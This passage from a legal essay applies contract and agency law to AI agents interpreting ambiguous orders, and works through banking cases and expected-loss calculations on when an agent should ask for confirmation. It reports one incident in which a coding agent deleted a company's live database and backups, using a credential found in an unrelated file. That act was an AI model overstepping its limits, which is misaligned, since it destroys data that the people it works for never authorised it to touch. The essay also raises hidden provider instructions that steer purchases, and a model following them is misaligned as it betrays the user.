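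There is a respectable case for reading the order against the manager. She chose the words, she alone knew what she wanted, and she could have made the order clear by adding one word. If users never bore the losses from their unclear orders, providers would recover those losses through their fees, and careful users would pay part of them. *Kingston* also shows that judges have been willing to treat a principal as the author of his orders. The case against the employer is stronger, because it could take its time drafting its standing instruction and knew that the AI agent would apply it to every purchase.

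But the provider, not the manager, designed the channel. It chose to take orders as a line of free text, with no field for the pack size, and it supplied the software that reads the line. A form with boxes marked "reams" and "cartons" would have prevented the problem for every customer. The manager also had no say in the terms of service. The test in *Joyner*, based on who actually chose the form of expression, helps answer part of the question of whose words these are. If she clicks on a suggested order that reads "10 × usual paper", the provider wrote those words even though she sent them. The words are hers if she types them herself, although the provider still chose the format.

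Insurance cases are easier because the insurer writes the policy, knows more about the risks and has more bargaining power, so all three reasons for the rule support reading unclear words against it. When a manager types an order to an AI agent, the manager is the author, but the provider has more power and knows far more about how its software interprets instructions. Section 206 mentions only authorship, so a court that applied it mechanically would miss the other two reasons, which give the manager a good deal of support.

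The best approach is probably to identify the words that caused the dispute. For example, it may be unclear whether the provider's phrase "orders placed on your instructions" covers ten cartons bought for somebody who asked for reams. The provider wrote that phrase for all its customers, so every reason for the rule applies. Under Section 211 of the Restatement, also in Open Casebook, courts should, where reasonable, interpret a standard form alike for everyone in the same position, whatever each of them knew. Horton thinks this uniformity is the real justification for the strict version of the rule, because a mass-produced clause is of little use even to its author if it means something different in each contract. That argument does not extend to an order the manager typed once, for one purchase.

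Sometimes two instructions are each clear alone and become ambiguous only when software combines them. "Ten more of the usual" might clearly mean reams, and "buy in bulk where sensible" might also be clear. The manager and her employer each wrote a clear instruction, and the provider designed the combination but wrote neither instruction. A court would have to decide the case on grounds other than *contra proferentem*.

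Providers may also try to exclude the rule. Trans-Lex has collected contract clauses that do this. Most of these clauses state that both sides negotiated the text together, often with their lawyers. Such a statement would be false if it appeared in terms that a user accepts with a click. Leib and Thel suggest that an author's ability to exclude the rule this way may depend on whether a court treats the rule as a mere tie-breaker or as a policy that protects the weaker party.

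### Why an AI agent should not use the rule

If an AI agent applied section 206 to the manager's order, it would look for the reasonable meaning that operates against her, because she wrote the words. To do this reliably, it would have to work out whether she wanted reams or cartons and then buy the other. If it could not tell, it might go by price and spend $500 whenever it could have spent $60, which would benefit a provider that earned a commission on cartons.

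Courts avoid this absurdity because they act after a dispute has begun. By then each side has said which meaning it favours, which neither has done when the order first arrives, and the judge only needs to know who wrote the words. Washington's directions to the jury fit this distinction. He had told them that an agent with discretion must use it for his employer's benefit, so while the *Eliza* lay in harbour, the defendants had to weigh up the two voyages and choose the better one. The reading against Kingston mattered only later, when the jury had to decide whether the defendants had broken their orders.

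Reading standing instructions against the people who wrote them would be just as bad. If an employer told an AI agent to place "no order above $100" and the agent resolved every doubt against the employer, it could split a purchase of ten cartons into five orders of $100 each. Someone has to word every limit on an AI agent's powers, so this way of reading would weaken all of those limits.

The rule still has a modest role in allocating losses afterwards. It can help decide who pays for the unwanted paper when both readings were reasonable and neither side had better reason to know what the other meant. Unclear standing instructions then count against the employer, and unclear terms or suggested wording count against the provider. An unclear line that the manager typed herself counts against her, but only slightly if the provider could have offered her a choice of pack size and did not.

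## How a representative should read a principal's instructions

An AI agent cannot sensibly choose between readings by asking who wrote the words, so it needs some other rule. Agency law has one for people who have just received an order and must decide what to do about it. Its main modern statement is section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reprints. The section concerns actual authority, which is what a representative reasonably believes the principal wants done, given what she has said and done. It has three parts:

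1. A representative may do whatever the principal's words and conduct designate or imply. He may also do what is "necessary or incidental" to achieving her objectives, as he reasonably understands them when he decides how to act.
2. If he knows what the principal means by her words, he must read them that way. If he doesn't, he must read them as a reasonable person in his position would, in light of the context, the circumstances of which he has notice and his fiduciary duty to her.
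3. His view of her objectives must fit what she has said and done, and what a reasonable person in his position would infer from the circumstances in which she engaged him.

Under this test, the original paper order means ten reams, as it does under contract law. But agency law reaches that answer by different reasoning, and in less clear cases the answers can differ too.

### What loyalty adds

A supplier who has seen the manager's note saying "we need ten cartons" has to treat her order as one for cartons, and so does her representative. Their positions differ when they have a good excuse for misreading her. An innocent supplier's understanding can become the agreed meaning of the contract, and the manager then has to pay for what he delivers. A representative cannot hold her to his own understanding. A good excuse protects him from blame, but his job is still to get her what she meant,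 and once he learns that she meant cartons he has to act on it.

When the words have two reasonable readings, a supplier can honestly choose the one that suits him, as the seller in the chicken case did. A representative has to interpret them in light of his duty of loyalty. If the past orders support both readings and he can't reach the manager, that duty favours reams, because she could more easily correct a mistaken order for reams.

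A court normally reads a contract as the parties understood it when they made it, but a representative has to interpret his instructions when he acts on them. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes the representative's duty as interpreting instructions faithfully, as he reasonably understands the principal would wish at that time. Under the American Law Institute's section 3.09, his authority ends when he should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree to the act. Suppose the manager writes on Monday, "Order the paper on Friday", and on Wednesday the company announces that it is closing her office. A supplier who had signed a contract on Monday could insist on it, but a representative who placed the order on Friday without contacting her first would probably have exceeded his authority.

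Her purposes also count, but they can't justify a reading that doesn't fit what she wrote. Even a representative who knows how much paper the mailing needs can't read "ten" as forty reams or four cartons. He should tell her about the discrepancy and let her change the order.

### "Buy no more horses"

In an earlier essay on interpreting instructions, DeMott, who drafted the Third Restatement as its reporter, gave the example of a menagerie owner who orders the manager to "Buy no more horses." The manager may have trouble applying this order even though its words seem clear.

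Suppose the owner has always called her zebras "horses", and the manager knows this. He must not buy a zebra, even though zebras aren't horses in the ordinary sense, because a meaning he knows takes priority over the ordinary one. A new manager who had never heard her talk about zebras could reasonably buy one, and he would not be at fault for misunderstanding her.

If an owner tells her stable manager not to buy any more horses and then a horse dies, the order can be read in two ways. She may have meant "keep the number we have", which would allow a replacement, or "spend no more money on horses", which wouldn't. The manager can reasonably replace the horse if she gave the order after complaining that the stable was full, but not if she gave it after worrying over the accounts. If he has no idea why she gave it, he should follow it literally and not buy a horse, since a week without a replacement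 will seldom do much harm and a purchase is harder to undo.

If a dealer makes the more tempting offer of a $2,000 horse for $900, the manager can still only tell the owner about it, even if he feels sure that she would be delighted. Anyone who forbids a purchase knows that bargains sometimes turn up, and her order would achieve very little if each one were an exception. The manager would also be spending the owner's money, so he can't take a chance that a dealer could take with his own.

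The manager may also think the owner's order foolish, perhaps because visitors come mainly for the horses. Section 8.09 requires him to comply with all lawful instructions and makes no exception for unwise ones. DeMott explains why by contrasting a representative with a trustee. A trustee stands in for the person he serves and acts in her best interests, while a representative is "an extension of the principal" and remains under her control. The manager can argue with the owner or resign, but he can't read his own opinion into her order. Agency law therefore doesn't let him interpret her instructions as whatever she would want if she were rational and informed, which is one of the goals Gabriel lists for AI.

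Literal obedience can also harm the owner. Suppose that the day before she gave the order, the manager agreed on her behalf to buy a horse and paid a $500 deposit. If he refuses to complete the purchase, she loses the deposit and the seller may sue her. "Buy no more" most naturally refers to new purchases, so if he can't ask her first, he should probably pay the balance. Or suppose a flood is rising, the owner is at sea, and the only way to move the animals is to buy a neighbour's two carthorses. A reasonable manager would conclude that she hadn't been thinking of floods when she gave the order.

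The harm matters in both cases because it is evidence of what she meant, but it does not entitle him to override a meaning that is already clear. If she had said "no more horses, whatever happens", he would have to find some other way to move the animals. Interpreting an instruction can be hard to distinguish from overriding it, and a manager who wants to buy horses will be inclined to see emergencies where there are none. The duty of loyalty is supposed to correct for that inclination, but it works only if he notices the inclination.

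### When a careful reading is wrong

The leading case on a representative who reasonably misreads an order is *Ireland v. Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided in 1872. Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to a firm in Mauritius asking it to ship him 500 tons of sugar, at a maximum price covering cost, freight and insurance. He added that fifty tons more or less did not matter if this helped the firm find a suitable ship. The firm bought and shipped about 400 tons, and Livingston refused to accept it. He thought he had ordered a single cargo of about 500 tons, while the firm thought it could send whatever amount it was able to buy at his price.

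The lower courts disagreed, but the House of Lords decided for the firm. Lord Chelmsford reasoned that if an order can bear two meanings and the representative honestly adopts one, the principal can't disown the act because he intended the other, since he should have written a clearer order. The rule covers both the representative's liability and his authority, so he has not broken his instructions and the principal has to accept what he did.

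English judges had already read a principal's instruction generously in *Boden v. French* (1851). The principal told his representative to sell goods at a price that would realise 15 shillings a ton, "net cash". The representative sold them at 15 shillings and sixpence, with two months to pay. The court held that this was within his authority, because the instruction could fairly mean a price that would eventually bring in 15 shillings after an allowance for interest.

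The same words can have different consequences in a different relationship. In *Kinnear v. Powell*, an 1893 New York case, the plaintiff claimed $2,655 because a ship's charter did not provide for part of the cargo to go to Calcutta at a lower rate. The court remarked that the defendants would not have been liable if the disputed phrase had appeared in the plaintiff's letters of instruction to them, because a principal has to accept an honest and permissible reading of his own ambiguous orders.

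Judges later extended the rule. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (High Court of Australia, 1906), a New York paper manufacturer had appointed a Sydney firm to sell for it, under a document that required all contracts to "be submitted for approval". Customers sued on a contract the firm had made without that approval. The court thought the clause could reasonably be read as allowing the firm to make provisional contracts, which would bind the manufacturer unless it objected within a reasonable time. Even customers who had read the document could have relied on that reading.

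The boldest extension came from Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, in *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (1921). Samuel Weiss, a London merchant, dealt with Alim, a Colombo seller, through Gordon Bonas, who worked in Calcutta and Madras. At Easter 1916 Bonas cabled Weiss an offer from Alim of 150 tons of coconut oil. Weiss could find no buyers during the holidays, so he cabled back, "Oil holidays. You cable Alim renew." He wanted Alim to repeat the offer so that he could look for a buyer in London. Bonas did not understand the cable and, instead of asking Weiss, forwarded it to Alim with the request "Telegraph me what this means." Alim's manager replied that Weiss presumably wanted the offer renewed. Bonas then accepted the 150 tons at £57 10s a ton. The next day Weiss cabled that he did not confirm the purchase.

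Chief Justice Bertram held that the purchase bound Weiss. He admitted that the cable, strictly read, was not ambiguous and contained no direction to accept anything. But he wrote that cables are short and leave the reader to fill something in, and that Bonas could reasonably have thought a direction to accept was implied. Bertram acknowledged that this carried the rule in *Ireland* "a step further".

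It arguably went too far. Asking for a fresh offer would have cost only the price of a cable, while accepting one committed Weiss to thousands of pounds, and a representative who had his principal's interests in mind would have noticed the difference. Bonas had also shown that he didn't understand the message. Section 2.02 would make his reading harder to defend, because its test includes the duty of loyalty. The result did not depend on this reasoning, because Bertram also held that Weiss had led the seller to believe that Bonas could buy for him, and that Weiss had later adopted the contract by taking delivery of 48 tons.

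The rule has other limits. The words must be capable of bearing the representative's reading, and the instructions for Kingston's ship could not bear the reading of the defendants who sent it to New York. In *Bertram v. Godfray* (1830), a representative had undertaken to sell stock when the price stood "at 85 or over". He had to sell when it reached 85 and could not wait for a better price. The reading must also be honest, so a representative who chose cartons because he earned a commission on them would have no protection. A representative who sees that an order is ambiguous and could easily ask what it means may also not be free to guess.

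Courts read formal documents more strictly than informal instructions. English courts traditionally read a power of attorney, a formal deed that authorises one person to act for another, as giving only the powers that it states or necessarily implies. One such deed allowed a representative to "negotiate, make sale, dispose of, assign and transfer" property, and the court held that he could not pledge it as security for a loan. Courts interpret informal instructions more liberally, in light of their purpose and the customs of the trade. This distinction could be useful for AI agents. The manager's typed order is an informal instruction and needs a generous reading. A setting that limits the AI agent to $100 per order, or lets it read files but not delete them, is closer to a power of attorney. The agent should read such a limit strictly, so that the person who sets it doesn't have to rule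 out every clever interpretation.

An AI agent's reading of the paper order can therefore match what the manager meant, be wrong but reasonable, or be wrong in a way that a careful representative would have avoided. Courts applying contract law often do not need to separate the last two, because they are deciding what the parties agreed. Anyone assessing an AI agent needs to separate them, because a wrong but reasonable reading suggests that the manager should write clearer orders, while an unreasonable one suggests that the provider should fix the software.

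### How much an AI agent has notice of

The test refers to a reasonable person "in the agent's position", and an AI agent's position can be unusual. A clerk who started on Monday knows only what the manager has told him since then, while an AI agent that has processed three years of her email has notice of far more. A reading that would be excusable in the clerk may therefore not be excusable in the AI agent. If four of those emails told colleagues that "the usual" now means recycled paper, the AI agent would be at fault for buying the old brand, though the clerk would not.

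Under the Restatement's broad definition, a person has notice of a fact if he knows it, has reason to know it, has received a proper notification of it, or should know it to fulfil a duty to somebody else. This raises the earlier problem of files that an AI agent could have opened but didn't. Once the AI agent has retrieved a message for the current task, though, there is little room to dispute notice of its contents. A human assistant might say that he read the message in 2024 and forgot it, but a provider whose software can search the same mailbox in seconds has much less of an excuse, particularly if it advertises the product's memory.

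More information can support more than one reading. Suppose the manager wrote three years ago, "Always get cartons, they're cheaper", but has ordered loose reams every month for the past year. The old message is more explicit, but the test is what she wants now, and the twelve recent orders are better evidence of that. An AI agent that gave every stored message equal weight would understand her less well than the clerk, despite having more information.

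Some of the messages were also never meant as instructions. The manager may have told a friend that she would love to cancel every office subscription. A representative who came across that remark while looking for a supplier's address would not cancel them. Under Section 2.02, his authority depends on what the principal conveys to him, and she did not convey the remark to him. It may still help him interpret a later instruction that is ambiguous. An AI agent with access to a whole mailbox needs to make this distinction constantly, because it sees many messages that were not addressed to it.

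### The developers' own rules

Two of the largest developers have published rules on how their models should read instructions, and both sets of rules come close to section 2.02 in places. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec directs models to consider the intent and context behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". It also separates what a person is asking for from the goal behind it and from standards she would not think to mention.

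In one of Anthropic's examples, a programmer asks for help with a single bug. She presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. If she wants the bug fixed in a way Claude thinks unwise, Claude can object but should then try to do it her way. A good manager of the menagerie would treat the bargain horse and the foolish order in much the same way.

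The biggest difference from agency law is whose wishes count. Section 2.02 assumes that the representative is interpreting the words of one principal. OpenAI asks its models to consider the goals of developers, users, third parties and OpenAI itself when they interpret an instruction. Anthropic uses the word "principals" for itself, the companies that build products on Claude, and users, and generally gives them different degrees of trust. A human representative who consulted his employment agency's preferences to work out what "the usual paper" meant would be acting oddly and possibly disloyally.

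Agency law, as the American Law Institute states it, lets a representative act for more than one principal in the same transaction. If the principals are dealing with each other, he must tell each of them that he acts for the other. He must also disclose any facts that would reasonably affect their judgement, unless they already know them or don't want to. An AI agent with a system prompt that the user never sees can easily fail to meet these requirements. If the company behind the manager's AI agent also sells paper, and has told the agent in such a prompt to favour its own brand, the manager doesn't know that her buyer is also taking orders from a seller.

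Both developers set some limits here. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. Anthropic lets companies restrict what Claude will do for users, but not use Claude against them. These rules would prevent the worst cases, but they protect users only from the more serious kinds of disloyalty, whereas a representative owes the principal loyalty as a matter of course. An honest purchasing clerk would not favor the provider's paper whenever the order is vague, but an AI agent that did so slightly would hardly be working against the manager in the sense Anthropic's rule forbids.

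### What is incidental to a task

Most instructions leave out nearly everything the representative will have to do. Open Casebook gives the example of a principal who sends a driver across the country with a package. The driver can buy petrol on her account because the journey requires it, but he can't sell his house on her account, because no reasonable person would think that incidental to delivering a package.

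What counts as incidental depends on the principal and the setting as well as the task. English courts once had to decide whether agents given much the same instruction, to sell a horse, could also guarantee that it was sound. A horse dealer's agent could, because dealers usually gave such guarantees. A private owner's servant could do so at a public fair but not in a private sale.

Accepting the other side's terms is a common incidental act, which AI agents perform whenever they click "I agree". The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes an appeal about homeowners whose roofers had ordered, opened and installed shingles from packages that carried contract terms. The court held that the terms bound the homeowners because the roofers' authority to buy and install the shingles included authority to accept the terms of sale.

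That reasoning doesn't extend to terms unrelated to the task. Open Casebook imagines a collector named Paul who sends Adam to buy old gaming books. The seller, who bullied Paul at school, slips in a clause that sends any claim about the bullying to private arbitration. Adam has no authority to sign it, because the clause has nothing to do with books. Open Casebook bases a variation on a 2018 case in which a court held that a tax and estate planning lawyer had no authority to sign the arbitration agreement he had signed in a hospital's admission form. An AI agent buying paper could therefore accept the supplier's delivery and returns policy, but it would need the manager's agreement to a clause that gave the supplier the office's customer list.

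The destruction of a company's database in April 2026 is a more serious test. The company, PocketOS, makes software for car rental businesses, and its founder, Jer Crane, published the main first-hand account on X. By Crane's account, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent met a problem with its credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. It used an access token that it had found in an unrelated file and that PocketOS had created for managing web domains. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database that customers relied on, along with its backups.

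Nobody had told the AI agent to delete anything, so its authority to do so would have to come from the words "necessary or incidental". The deletion was clearly not necessary, because the AI agent could have stopped and reported that its credentials did not work. Whether it was incidental depends on what developers ordinarily do. The AI agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Some teams routinely delete and rebuild test systems, and a representative in such a team might reasonably think that he could do the same, but no team treats deleting its customers' data as routine. The AI agent's guess about which system it was deleting was wrong, and a careful representative would have checked before acting on it.

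Older cases support this conclusion. An English court held in the 1840s that the manager of a mine could buy supplies on the owners' credit but could not borrow money in their name, however badly the mine needed it. A representative lacks authority for a kind of act that his job does not involve, even if the act might solve a real problem. Authority to create or repair something also does not normally include authority to destroy it. In another case, the court held that a broker with authority to arrange an insurance policy had no authority to cancel it afterward.

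Being able to do something is also different from having authority to do it. The mine manager could physically sign for a loan without having authority to borrow. Similarly, an office manager who leaves her payment card on her desk has not told her assistant to use it. PocketOS had left the token, a powerful credential, where software could find it. That may matter a great deal when the parties argue about who should pay, but it has no bearing on what the company wanted.

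### Whether agency law fits at all

Many lawyers would object that none of these rules apply to an AI agent because it is not a representative. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency and partnership, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense, even when it serves as a go-between. Pei and co-authors extend the objection to today's systems, arguing that too many parties control an AI agent for any one person to be its principal, and that the software cannot owe anyone loyalty or care.

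DeMott's account of agency strengthens this objection. She treats loyalty as part of the definition, so a relationship without it "is not one of agency". The principal's right of control is equally essential. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), the campaigners behind a California ballot measure claimed to be defending it in court as agents of the state. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim, partly because the campaigners "answer to no one" and decided for themselves what to argue.

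*Johnson v. Priceline.com*, which DeMott also discusses, is a closer case for AI agents. Customers of Priceline, an online travel company, named a price, an area and a minimum star rating, and the company's software looked for a hotel room. The company accepted a bid only if it could get the room for less, and it kept the difference without telling the customers. They argued that Priceline was their travel agent and owed them loyalty. The court dismissed the claim because the customers had no control over how Priceline obtained the rooms. A provider whose AI agent shops for the manager could well argue that she lacks control too, although, unlike Priceline's customers, she can give the agent detailed instructions and stop it halfway.

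The objection that several parties shape what an AI agent does is partly right. The developer trains the model, another company may write its standing instructions, the manager's employer sets a budget, and the manager types the order. Agency law can handle instructions from several people, but it has no good category for someone who shapes a representative's habits before he meets his principal. The developer controls how the AI agent tends to read "the usual" without instructing it to buy paper.

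Riedl and Desai reply that the standard can guide the design of AI agents without making software a legal representative. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) similarly uses agency law as a source of questions about delegation: what the principal cannot see, how much discretion she has given the system, and whose interests it serves. He doubts that the law's usual tools of incentives, monitoring and punishment will work well on software that acts quickly and for reasons that are hard to inspect. The standard could still be right even if these tools fail to enforce it.

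This reply works well for most of section 2.02. An engineer can build a system that looks for evidence of the principal's own usage, considers context, and then checks whether an act is a normal part of the task. A tester can compare the result with what a reasonable person with the same information would have done. For most purposes, a log of what the AI agent retrieved can be treated as what it "knew".

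Loyalty is harder to apply to an AI agent than the rest of the test. In the section, it decides between readings that are otherwise equally good, so an AI agent that applies the rest of the test without it will sometimes pick cartons where a faithful assistant would pick reams. Software can be built to favour the user's interests in such cases, but the provider can quickly change how it behaves, and only the provider can make a promise that the manager could hold someone to. DeMott notes that a principal can agree to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but only if she knows the material facts and agrees to a specific act or type of act. Before its AI agent bought any cartons for the manager, a provider that followed this rule would have to tell her that it earns a commission on them. A sentence in the terms of service about "commercial partners" would not be enough.

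## When to confirm before acting

A loyal representative who has read everything he should, and still can't tell whether the manager wants reams or cartons, can ask her. The law doesn't expect him to ask about every order. English judges have mostly used banking cases to work out when he should. Those cases apply more widely because a bank acts as its customer's representative when it pays money on her orders. In *Westminster Bank Ltd v Hilton* (1926), Lord Atkinson described a cheque as an order from the principal to her agent.

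### When the law expects a question

In *European Asian Bank AG v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), Lord Justice Robert Goff said that a person who receives instructions can normally expect to act on them without further inquiry. But if the document is obviously ambiguous, it may well be right to ask the principal to clarify first, if time permits, "especially with the facilities of modern communications available to him". Lord Leggatt (2023), in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC*, quoted this passage to qualify the rule in *Ireland v. Livingston*, which protects a representative who reasonably misreads an ambiguous order. A representative who saw the ambiguity and could easily have asked about it may not have acted reasonably.

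An AI agent can message the manager in a second, and an order for paper can usually wait an hour, so in most cases whether the agent should confirm depends on whether it could have seen the ambiguity. If the file contains orders for both reams and cartons, the ambiguity is obvious. If the file and the catalogue show only one size, the agent has no reason to ask, just as nothing in the cotton contract indicated that there was a second *Peerless*.

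A clear answer can protect the person who asked as well as inform him. In Goff's case, European Asian Bank sued Punjab and Sind Bank over a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay for goods when it receives the right documents. According to the headnote in Lloyd's Law Reports, the dispute began when Indian buyers of cloves from Singapore heard that the ship and its cargo were lost, and persuaded an Indian court to stop Punjab and Sind Bank from paying. European Asian Bank had already paid the seller, relying on the letter of credit. Before paying, it had sent the documents to Punjab and Sind Bank to ask whether it would accept them. European Asian Bank won without a full trial because Punjab and Sind Bank had told it unequivocally in its messages that it would be paid.

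Judges can disagree about how much doubt should prompt a question. In *Hilton*, a customer sent his bank a telegram to stop a cheque. He gave the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number, and the bank paid the cheque. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have asked whether the number was a slip. The House of Lords accepted that the bank owed a duty of care but found that it had not breached it. Both views are defensible. The payee and amount matched the cheque the bank paid, but only the number identifies a cheque exactly, and people do write two cheques to the same person for the same sum.

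Half a century later, the Ontario Court of Appeal considered a similar slip in *Remfor Industries Ltd v Bank of Montreal*. A company asked its bank to stop a cheque for $10,853 and gave the correct number, date and payee, but gave the amount as $10,800. The bank's computer alerted the clerks only if the amount matched exactly, so they certified the cheque without asking anyone. The court held that the bank was not excused by having given its computer so little of the customer's information. A provider would likewise struggle to excuse itself if its AI agent discarded the part of an instruction that should have raised a doubt.

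When an order is clear and valid, the bank must carry it out promptly. In *Philipp*, Leggatt explained that a duty to take care applies only where the bank has some latitude, for example because the customer has not said how to transfer the money, or where there is doubt about the order. It is not the bank's role to consider whether the payment is wise. Asking about a clear order can even be a failure to do the job. If the manager writes "Order ten reams of the usual paper before noon" and the AI agent is still waiting at one o'clock for her to confirm, it has not done what she asked.

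The doubt may also concern who gave the order. If a bank has reasonable grounds to believe that a customer's representative is using his signature to steal from her, it must check with her before it pays. The Court of Appeal has described the necessary level of suspicion as "a serious or real possibility, albeit not amounting to a probability". An AI agent faces the same kind of doubt when an email that appears to come from the supplier gives new bank details for the next payment. The email's meaning is clear, but the manager may know nothing about it. The agent should ask her directly rather than reply to the email, because a fraudulent sender would confirm the details.

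### What a question is worth

The cases identify what matters, but they don't establish how likely or how harmful an error has to be before a question is worthwhile. A simple calculation can help. For each reading, the agent multiplies the chance that the reading is wrong by the loss if it is, which gives the expected loss from acting on it. If asking would cause less loss than the smallest of these, the agent should ask. Otherwise, it should act on the reading with the smallest expected loss. The calculation assumes that the answer will settle the matter.

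Suppose the supplier will now take back unwanted cartons for a $100 restocking charge, so that wrongly buying cartons costs $100 and not the $440 of the earlier example. Wrongly buying reams costs $15 for a second delivery. A question costs $2, which is two minutes of the manager's time at $60 an hour. If p is the chance that she means cartons, then

expected loss from buying reams = $15 × p

expected loss from buying cartons = $100 × (1 − p).

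| Chance that she means cartons | Expected loss from reams | Expected loss from cartons | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.50 | $90 | Buy reams |
| 30% | $4.50 | $70 | Ask |
| 80% | $12 | $20 | Ask |
| 99% | $14.85 | $1 | Buy cartons |

Even when the AI agent is 80% sure that cartons were meant, buying them risks more than buying reams, and asking is better than either. Wrongly buying cartons costs so much more than wrongly buying reams that the agent has to be more than 98% sure before it buys cartons without asking, compared with about 87% for reams.

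At 80%, if the manager were out of reach, the calculation would favour reams. That is slightly awkward for a representative, because he would be buying what he thinks she probably didn't mean. He could defend the purchase as a first instalment, since the office will use ten reams anyway and she can order more. But his authority depends on what he reasonably believes she wants, and buying something he expects to disappoint her stretches it. He should at least tell her what he has bought and why.

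In the original story, with twelve orders for reams on file, a sensible reader might put the chance that the manager had cartons in mind at 10%. The AI agent would then order reams without asking, and it would be wrong, because she secretly did have cartons in mind. The rule allows some errors like this because, at that level of doubt, asking every month would cost her $24 a year and save her $18.

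One way to get these percentages is to have the AI agent estimate them. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the agent report two numbers at each step, one for how confident it is in its next action and one for how incomplete the request seems. The system asks the user for clarification if the second number reaches a set threshold. Separating the numbers is sensible because an agent may be unsure which of fifty similar shirts best fits a full description, or it may be unsure because the user never mentioned a size, which only the user can supply. But a single threshold doesn't reflect what an error would cost. In the paper order, the agent should start asking when the chance of cartons passes 13%. If the second delivery cost $150 instead of $15, the agent should start asking at a little over 1%.

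Matsnev also notes that AI agents tend to be overconfident, which leads them to underestimate the risk. An AI agent that puts the chance of cartons at 5% when it is really 30% will calculate a risk of 75 cents and order reams, although the true figure is $4.50. If the provider finds that 30% of the orders to which its AI agent gave a 5% chance of error were wrong, it can partly correct for this by adjusting the figure before using it.

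The value of a question also depends on what the answer will reveal. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to ask better questions by scoring each one on how much the reply raised the probability the model gave to the user's real goal. The score is the change in the logarithm of that probability, averaged over the words or word fragments that describe the goal. An irrelevant question, such as one about the colour of the office printer, would score close to zero, and so would a vague one such as "Can you tell me more?" if the user's reply added nothing. Not asking scores zero, so the scoring doesn't reward needless questions.

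This score measures how much information an answer would provide, not how much money depends on it. A question that settles an even choice between two readings scores the same whether $5 or $5,000 is at stake. An AI agent that used only this score might ask which colour of folder the manager prefers and then guess the quantity, so it also needs to consider the expected loss from guessing wrong.

### Wrong answers, late answers and habitual ones

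The calculation assumed that the answer would settle the matter, but the manager may misread the question or reply in a hurry. Suppose the chance that she means cartons is 30% and she gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If the AI agent always follows her answer, the expected loss from wrong answers is

0.1 × (0.3 × $15 + 0.7 × $100) = $7.45.

Adding the $2 cost of asking brings the total to $9.45, more than twice the expected loss from ordering reams without asking. Asking is worthwhile here only if she answers wrongly less than about one time in thirty.

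Most of the $7.45 comes from one error, in which she wants reams but says "cartons". The AI agent can make that error much less likely by asking, "Ten reams for $60, or ten cartons (100 reams) for $500?" This wording gives her two chances to notice that $500 is too much, while "Cartons, right?" gives her none.

If the AI agent asks her and she answers "cartons", agency law treats her answer as a new and clear instruction. A representative has to follow it or, if he has good reason to think that she misread the question, ask again. A statistician might suggest treating her answer as one more piece of evidence instead. On these figures, it raises the chance that she means cartons from 30% to 79%, but reams still have the smaller expected loss, so the AI agent would order reams after she had said "cartons", which agency law doesn't allow. The AI agent shouldn't ask if no answer could change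 what it is going to do.

Goff added "if time permits" because asking can cause delay, so a deadline is often a reason to ask early. Suppose the order must reach the supplier by noon, missing the deadline would cost the office $20, and there is a one in four chance that the manager won't reply in time. Waiting for her reply however long it takes adds $5 to the expected cost of asking, bringing it to $7. If the chance that she meant cartons is 30%, the AI agent would do better to order reams without asking, at an expected loss of $4.50. It would do better still to ask at nine o'clock and order reams if it has heard nothing by 11:55. That costs $2 for the question plus a quarter of $4.50 for the times she doesn't answer, or about $3.13 in all.

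Some civil codes generally require a representative to consult the principal before departing from her instructions, although these rules don't address a representative who is unsure what the instructions mean. Section 665 of the German Civil Code, translated in LawEuro's *Title 12. Mandate, contract for the management of the affairs of another*, requires him to tell her beforehand and wait for her decision, unless delay would be dangerous. Article 397 of the Swiss Code of Obligations, in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 30 March 1911*, lets him depart from his instructions only if circumstances prevent him from getting her permission and he can safely assume that she would have given it.

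Neither code treats silence as consent. This matters because an AI agent can easily send a message such as "I'll switch to the cheaper brand at noon unless you object" that the manager may miss. If the manager asked for the usual brand and doesn't reply, the order is still for the usual brand. Defaulting to reams at 11:55 if the manager hasn't replied is different, because "ten more of the usual paper" can reasonably mean reams.

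People also approve things by habit. If the AI agent asks the manager to approve twenty purchases a day and all of them are fine, she will probably stop reading the requests. Her approval is then almost no evidence of what she wants, but the log records that she gave it, and a provider might later rely on that record against her. Each unnecessary question takes two minutes of her time and also makes her less likely to read the next one. A provider should consider all the questions its AI agent asks in a month, since each can look worthwhile by itself even when there are far too many in total.

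Judges have been wary of making banks check too often. In one of the cases that Leggatt reviewed, Lord Justice May thought that a bank should rarely hold up a cheque to make inquiries, given the vast number presented every day. An AI agent that lets routine orders through leaves the manager with more attention for unusual ones. It also helps if the agent asks questions that she can't answer by reflex. She can click "yes" to "Approve this order?" without reading it, but she has to choose an answer to "Reams or cartons?"

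### Acts that nobody can undo

The paper order involves small sums and a supplier who accepts returns. Suppose instead that the manager writes "Clear out the old supplier files", and that deleting the wrong folder would destroy records worth $50,000. If asking a question still costs $2, the AI agent should ask unless the chance that it has the wrong folder is below one in 25,000. Nobody can measure an AI agent's reliability on a particular instruction that precisely, and even an agent that reports being 99.99% sure is reporting a one in 10,000 chance of error, which is too high. In practice, the agent should confirm every deletion of this kind, however confident it is.

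A fixed rule also covers cases where the calculation of expected loss fails. The coding agent that destroyed PocketOS's database wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. If it had put a low enough probability on being wrong, the calculation would have supported going ahead. Averages are also a poor guide when one error could close the business, because the owner would have no later decisions over which to make up the loss.

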